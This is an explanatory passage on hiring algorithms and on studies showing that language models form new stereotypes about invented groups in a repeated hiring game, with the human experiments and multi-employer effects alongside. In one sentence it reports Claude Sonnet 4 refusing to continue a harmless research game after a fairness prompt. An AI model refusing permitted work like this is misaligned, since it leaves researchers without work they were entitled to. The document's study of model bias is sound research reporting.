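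Li and colleagues built two programs to choose whom to interview. Both began with the outcomes of interviews from 2016 and 2017, and then chose from the applicants of 2018 and early 2019, updating after every 100 applications. The ordinary program ranked people by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. It learned from the people it chose, but did not choose anyone in order to learn. The exploring program used:

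score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × exploration bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the existing data. If group membership were the only characteristic, and 10 of 100 past interviewees came from group B, the bonus would be 0.30 for an applicant from B and 0.03 for anyone else. With 1,000 past interviewees and the same proportions, the bonuses would fall to 0.09 and 0.01. The real program calculated the bonus from many characteristics, including education and work history, and Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average. But when 95% of applicants are rejected, small differences in score can change who gets an interview.

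| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Interviews leading to a hire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary program | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The programs' hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have done in an interview. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways, first by looking only at people the company had interviewed. Among those whom the exploring program ranked highly but recruiters tended not to favour, 16% to 20% were hired, compared with 4% to 6% of those whom only recruiters favoured.

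Recruiters might still have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants, who never appear in that comparison. The rates in the table therefore cover everyone the programs chose, and are estimated from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. The estimates are valid only if recruiters knew nothing important that was missing from the data. This assumption is reasonable because recruiters never met applicants at this stage and their software reduced each application to a fixed set of fields.

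The third method checks this using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the people chosen by strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they didn't. Li and colleagues then examined applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. Among them, those with high scores from the exploring program were more likely to be hired, and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic. High scores from the ordinary program also predicted hiring, but went less often to Black or Hispanic applicants.

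The results show that the company could have interviewed far more Black and Hispanic applicants and still hired a larger share of the people it interviewed. However, the ordinary program's estimated hiring rate was 5 points higher than the exploring program's, so the results don't show that the benefits of exploration outweigh its drawbacks. The gap may be a short-term effect of learning, and sixteen months may be too short to make up for it. Li and colleagues also simulated changes in applicant quality over time, and the exploring program was better at learning about them.

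The test was also limited because the programs could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed too, and because it defined success as meeting the company's own hiring standards, which may be biased. If Black and Hispanic applicants had proved weaker, the exploring program would eventually have chosen fewer of them, since its bonuses shrink as evidence accumulates.

### Who pays for the experiment

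Exploration costs an employer something if the group it tries turns out to be worse. Suppose the employer in the first example must make a fixed number of trial hires from B before returning to its usual rule:

| Trial hires from B | Chance of abandoning B if its true rate is 60% | Successes lost in the trial if its true rate is 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% | 0 |
| 10 | 41% | 1 |
| 50 | 12% | 5 |
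| 100 | 3% | 10 |

A large employer might willingly risk ten fewer successful hires while it learns about a group, to avoid ten fewer in every hundred hires it makes later. A small firm that hires five people a year would never make up the loss, which is the best argument for subsidizing this learning rather than requiring it.

The people hired as experiments also take a risk. Someone who leaves a secure job for one that doesn't work out may be worse off than if the employer had rejected them, and the knowledge gained from their failure benefits the employer and later applicants. If the employer is honest about its uncertainty, applicants can at least decide whether to take that risk. Refusing to experiment also harms people, because the 60% of group B who would have succeeded never get the chance.

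Other applicants also lose interviews when a program explores. In Li and colleagues' test, the exploring program reduced the Asian share of interviews from 57% to 43%, while the white share hardly changed. An Asian applicant who lost an interview to someone with a lower predicted chance of being hired could reasonably object. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the program's inputs shifted some interviews from white to Asian applicants, and the program still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than recruiters did.

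These downsides are much smaller when an employer experiments with interviews instead of jobs. An unsuccessful interview takes a few hours of each side's time and needn't appear on the applicant's record. A lender has no equally low-risk experiment, since it learns whether someone will repay only by lending them money.

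## Language models that assign jobs to invented groups

Li and colleagues' résumé programs learned by re-estimating a statistical model as results came in, but a language model can learn from a record of its earlier decisions in its prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models such a record in a hiring game with four invented groups. The groups were equally good at every job, but the models soon began to reserve different kinds of job for different groups, and most did so more strictly than people playing the same game.

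### The hiring game and the stratification index

The model plays a consultant to the mayor of a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, it fills one vacancy from four applicants, one each from the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It receives no information about the applicants except their groups, and it gets immediate feedback on whether each hire succeeded. Wu and colleagues instruct it to make as many successful hires as possible, but never tell it that every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

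The 20 jobs belong to four types, based on stereotypes of the people who do them. Americans tend to see doctors as warm and competent, lawyers as competent but cold, childcare aides as warm but less competent, and janitors as neither warm nor competent.

Every way of choosing has the same expected result, 36 successes out of 40. The group therefore has no response incentive, and segregation doesn't change the expected number of successes.

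Wu and colleagues measure segregation with a stratification index:

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of each group's job types

Entropy measures how evenly a group's hires fall across the four types. It is 2 if the hires are spread evenly, 1 if they are split equally between two types, and 0 if they are all in one type. An index of 2 therefore means that each group does only one type of job.

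| Who assigns the jobs | Stratification index |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The leading models in the study averaged 1.39 on the index. Random choice scores above zero because a group with about ten hires rarely gets a perfectly even mix. The index measures segregation, not exclusion. A model that gave all 40 jobs to Tufas would score 0, because the Tufas would have an even mix of jobs and nobody else would have any.

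Favourites varied about as much from one model run to the next as from one person to the next, which suggests that the models were responding to the feedback rather than to the sound of the names. Wu and colleagues also collected 400 first choices from each of five models, before any feedback. The index for these choices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, depending on the model and prompt. For 400 random hires, divided equally between the groups, it would be only about 0.02. Wu and colleagues compare their results with a random-choice figure of 0.25, but that figure is for 40 hires, and chance differences shrink as hires accumulate. The 0.23 came from Claude Sonnet 4 answering directly, which also gave the groups the most similar jobs from run to run, so some of its segregation may have been present before any feedback.

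### How an early success becomes a fixed assignment

Suppose the model hires an Aima as its first doctor, and the hire succeeds. When a similar job comes up, the model has one good result for the Aima and no results for the other groups. With the uniform prior of the last section, the estimated success rate is 67% for the Aima and 50% for each of the other groups. An employer that always chose the group with the highest estimate would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.1/0.9) of staying with its first choice forever.

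The game comes from *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025), which adds that employers generalize between similar jobs. In the paper's example, a manager hires someone from one group as a doctor and the hire fails. When a veterinarian job opens, the manager tries another group because the two jobs seem alike. One unlucky hire can therefore keep a group out of a whole type of work.

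Sticking with early successes doesn't fully explain the highest scores. If a model picked a group at random for each type of job and always kept that choice, two types would often go to the same group, and the index would average about 1.3. To reach 1.83, o3 must usually have given each type to a different group. It may have tried a new group whenever a new type of job came up, or assigned jobs as if the groups had different talents.

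Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test for bias in single answers, did worse in this game. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes. Haiku's implied index was below 0.23, about the same as random choice, so it may have looked fair only because it didn't use the feedback.

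### The human experiments

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (2022), Bai, Fiske and Griffiths had already shown with 2,404 adults that people can form inaccurate impressions of equally rewarding groups just by trying to maximize their own rewards. The later study added jobs with shared features to explain why stereotypes have more than one dimension. For example, people may see one group as friendly but incompetent and another as capable but cold.

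Its main experiment had 403 participants. Half made the hiring decisions themselves and earned a cent for each success, while the other half watched the mayor choose at random. The study's supplement reports how evenly hires were spread across the 16 combinations of group and job type, on a scale where a perfectly even spread scores 2.77. People who chose for themselves scored 2.17, and the mayor's random choices scored 2.65. When these participants were asked to place 100 imaginary new applicants from each group, those who had chosen for themselves segregated the applicants in much the same way.

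People who made their own hiring choices also saw bigger differences between the groups, with warmth and competence ratings 21% more spread out than those of people who had only watched random hiring. Most of the spread therefore also appeared among those who only watched, so the effect on impressions was much weaker than the effect on hiring.

A second experiment, with 807 people, tested three ways to encourage exploration. One was a bonus for variety:

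bonus = 1 / (number of earlier hires from that group for that type of job + 1)

Another lowered the success rate from 90% to 10%. The third used invented travel restrictions to make two of the four groups unavailable in 90% of rounds. The table shows the scores without any change, then the effect of each change:

| Condition | Evenness during the game | Evenness of imagined later hires | Spread of warmth and competence ratings |
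| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original game | 2.13 | 2.17 | 1.89 |
| Bonus for variety | +0.40 | +0.37 | −0.34 |
| 10% success rate | +0.41 | +0.36 | −0.63 |
| Groups unavailable at random | +0.33 | +0.18 | −0.33 |

The travel restrictions lost about half their effect on hiring after the game ended, but the bonus kept nearly all of its effect. In Dianat and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the gap returned when the payments stopped. One difference is that the firms in that experiment kept making real decisions for money, while Bai and colleagues asked about imaginary applicants.

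Segregation can arise in this game without any flaw in human thinking. Bai and colleagues also simulated players that used Thompson sampling, which chooses each group with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Although this method explores, it still segregated the groups much more than random choice did over 40 rounds.

### What reduced segregation by the models

Wu and colleagues tried changing the models' settings, the task, the instructions and the reward:

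| Change | Stratification index |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning step by step | Slightly lower in most models, often not significantly |
| More random sampling of words (temperature 1.5) | No significant change in three of four models; Qwen fell to 0.91 |
| Assigning refugees to cities, or conscripts to camps | 1.13 and 1.26 on average |
| 10% success rate | Lower, but at or below random choice in only two of the ten combinations of model and prompt |
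| Adding each refugee's age and education | Lower by 0.70 on average |
| Adding each refugee's hair colour and tattoo shape | Lower by 0.42 on average |
| Asking for fairness or describing fair values | Sometimes lower, but far less than with the reward |
| Rewarding variety | Below random choice in almost every case, except for Gemini |

Lower success rates help because a failed first hire is a reason to try someone else. The size of the effect depended on the prompt. At a 10% success rate, Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly, but 0.31 when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o did best under these conditions, so Wu and colleagues gave it more realistic success rates, ranging from 6% to 87% across jobs. Its index rose again, to 0.82 with direct answers and 0.60 with step-by-step reasoning.

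The results for personal information are harder to interpret because the index measures segregation only by ethnic group. Adding tattoo shape alone lowered the index by 0.44, about as much as adding age did (0.43), although tattoo shape is unlikely to predict how well a refugee will settle in a city. Some models may therefore have switched from guessing by ethnicity to guessing by another irrelevant feature, which the index would not detect.

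### Why a reward worked better than a request for fairness

Wu and colleagues tried three instructions about values. The first told the model to be fair, the second emphasized the model's own commitment to equality, and the third described the city as a place that values fairness. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play after the second. None of the instructions worked nearly as well as adding a reward for variety to the goal.

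The prompt described the reward, but the models weren't trained on it, so the experiment compares two ways of stating what the user wants. A request for fairness leaves the original goal in place and doesn't specify how many successful hires the model should risk for fairness. Always hiring from the group with the best record might even satisfy one interpretation of fairness, since it applies the same standard to everyone.

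The bonus from the human experiment, by contrast, gives every choice a value. Suppose one Tufa has succeeded as a doctor. Hiring another has an expected value of 0.67 for success plus a bonus of 0.5, or 1.17. Hiring from a new group has an expected value of 0.5 plus a bonus of 1, or 1.5, so even a player who considers only the next hire will switch. Over ten jobs of one type, hiring from a single group earns 2.9 points in bonuses, while dividing the jobs as evenly as possible earns 6.7. Across all four job types, the difference is 15 points, in a game where successful hires earn about 36 points in total.

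Wu and colleagues conclude that as models get better at pursuing goals, users need to state those goals more completely. That seems right, but the reward is based on almost exactly what the index measures. A low index therefore shows that the models can follow the reward, but not whether they still expect the groups to differ. Among people, the bonus did bring the ratings of the groups closer together.

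Wu and colleagues also tested a case in which the groups really were suited to different jobs. Here, the reward for variety lowered the success rate by discouraging correct assignments. A designer who doesn't know whether the groups differ can't tell in advance whether the reward will make assignments better or worse.

### Looking for differences that exist

In another version of the game, each group succeeded 90% of the time at one type of job and 85%, 80% and 75% of the time at the other three. After 40 rounds, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at each type. The models' answers were correct 26% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Doubling the number of rounds made no difference.

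Wu and colleagues blame this on too little exploration, but the test was very hard. In 80 rounds, a player who tried every group equally often would see only five results for each group at each type of job. If the player then named the group with the most successes, guessing if there was a tie, they would be right only about 39% of the time, and about a third of the time after 40 rounds. The models learned less than they could have, but they would not have learned much even with ideal exploration.

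### From one employer to many

Suppose a hundred employers each use a language model that learns only from that employer's own hires. Which groups a model favours varies from run to run, so different employers will favour different groups. A Weki whom one employer considers only for cleaning jobs can become a doctor somewhere else, and on average no group has to do worse than another. This no longer holds if employers share their records or if their models start with the same biases.

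Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, tested how sharing results affected ten managers who repeatedly hired from ten groups. When GPT-4o played the managers and the groups were equally good, each group got 5% to 15% of the jobs if managers learned only from their own hires. When managers saw each other's results, about 80% of hires came from a single group. In an experiment with 2,000 people, sharing results also usually led to one group getting more than half of the final round's hires.

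But when one group really was better, sharing results helped managers find it sooner. Sharing increased total successes by 17% among people and by about 5% among the GPT-4o managers. So employers that pool their records make better use of real differences but are also more likely to agree on one that doesn't exist.

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, instead studied opinions that language-model agents form about each other. Each agent was a worker known only by a number. The agents did random tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, and talked about the results. In some runs, another agent then took over as boss and assigned tasks based on the workers' history. Finally, the workers judged which jobs suited each of their colleagues. Guo and Xu measured how strongly these judgements tied a worker to one type of job:

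role stereotyping index = share of the largest job type × ln(number of job types)

With four types, the index ranges from 0.35 to 1.39. It averaged about 0.7 under random assignment (a share of about 50%) and about 0.9 under a boss (a share of about 65%).

The figure for random assignment is weak evidence of stereotyping. Someone who has done four random tasks will on average have done 53% of them in one category, so a colleague who only remembered that record could produce an index of 0.7. The increase under a boss is more convincing because it suggests the boss turned chance differences into regular roles. Guo and Xu also had a language model look for stereotypes in the logs, but it found them in at least 98% of runs with or without a boss, so this measure can't show the boss's effect. Each worker was an individual with a number, so the agents were forming opinions of individuals rather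 than groups.

### When every employer's model rejects the same people

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied biases that models have before they see any hiring results. They tested ten open models from different developers, each before and after post-training. The models chose between two invented applicants for a vacancy in one of 76 occupations. Bone and colleagues changed one applicant's name to suggest a different race or sex, and the graduation date to suggest a different age. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time.

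If ten models chose independently and each rejected half of the applicants, about 1% of applicants would be systemically excluded. If the models were identical, 50% would be. In the experiment, the rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

Most of the increase came from growing agreement about skills, degrees and experience, which may reflect better judgement. Agreement on demographic bias grew much less, but it determined which groups were excluded most. After post-training, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups, averaging 20.1% for applicants over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35. Post-training increased the bias against older applicants in eight of the ten models. Most models favoured women and Black applicants, as the models in Wang and colleagues' study did.

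Each applicant competed with one other person for one vacancy and might have won against someone else, so these figures don't mean that 17% of people would be unable to find a job. The models were also fairly small, because each had to run on a single chip. But shared biases weaken Aigner and Cain's argument that competition corrects false beliefs. If nearly all employers use models that underrate the same older applicants, few employers will be able to notice the opportunity to hire them.

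### How far the results apply to real hiring

Wu and colleagues' models knew only a group name, a job and a list of past results when they had to choose between people. A real employer has a résumé for each applicant and may wait months to learn whether a hire was good. Both differences should slow the growth of new stereotypes in real hiring. False beliefs are easy to identify in the game because the groups have equal success rates, but nobody in a real firm would know whether a pattern in the records reflected a real difference between groups.

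Existing stereotypes may also matter more than new ones. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that Americans associate with each, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash segregated them about as strongly as they had the invented groups. But each group now got similar jobs in every run, which suggests that the models were mostly repeating what they had learned in training. Bias from experience may therefore matter most for groups about which training has not given a model a stereotype, such as graduates of a new college.

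A model's memory in the game was limited to one conversation of 40 or 80 rounds. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool for making assignments, as an agent would have, the models still scored 1.11 and 1.42. Guo and Xu's boss had its workers' full history, but only within one simulation. None of these experiments tested an agent that carries memories from one hiring season to the next. A longer memory wouldn't necessarily help an agent that had stopped trying some groups.

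The newest models in Wu and colleagues' study date from 2025. Gao and Bai's experiment comes closest to a replication, but it used the older GPT-4o, and Bai worked on both studies. If the trend between generations has continued, current models will segregate the groups even more. But a more capable model might infer that the groups are equally good, since nearly every hire succeeds. Running the same 40 rounds on current models, and then asking them how the groups differ, would help show which of these happens.
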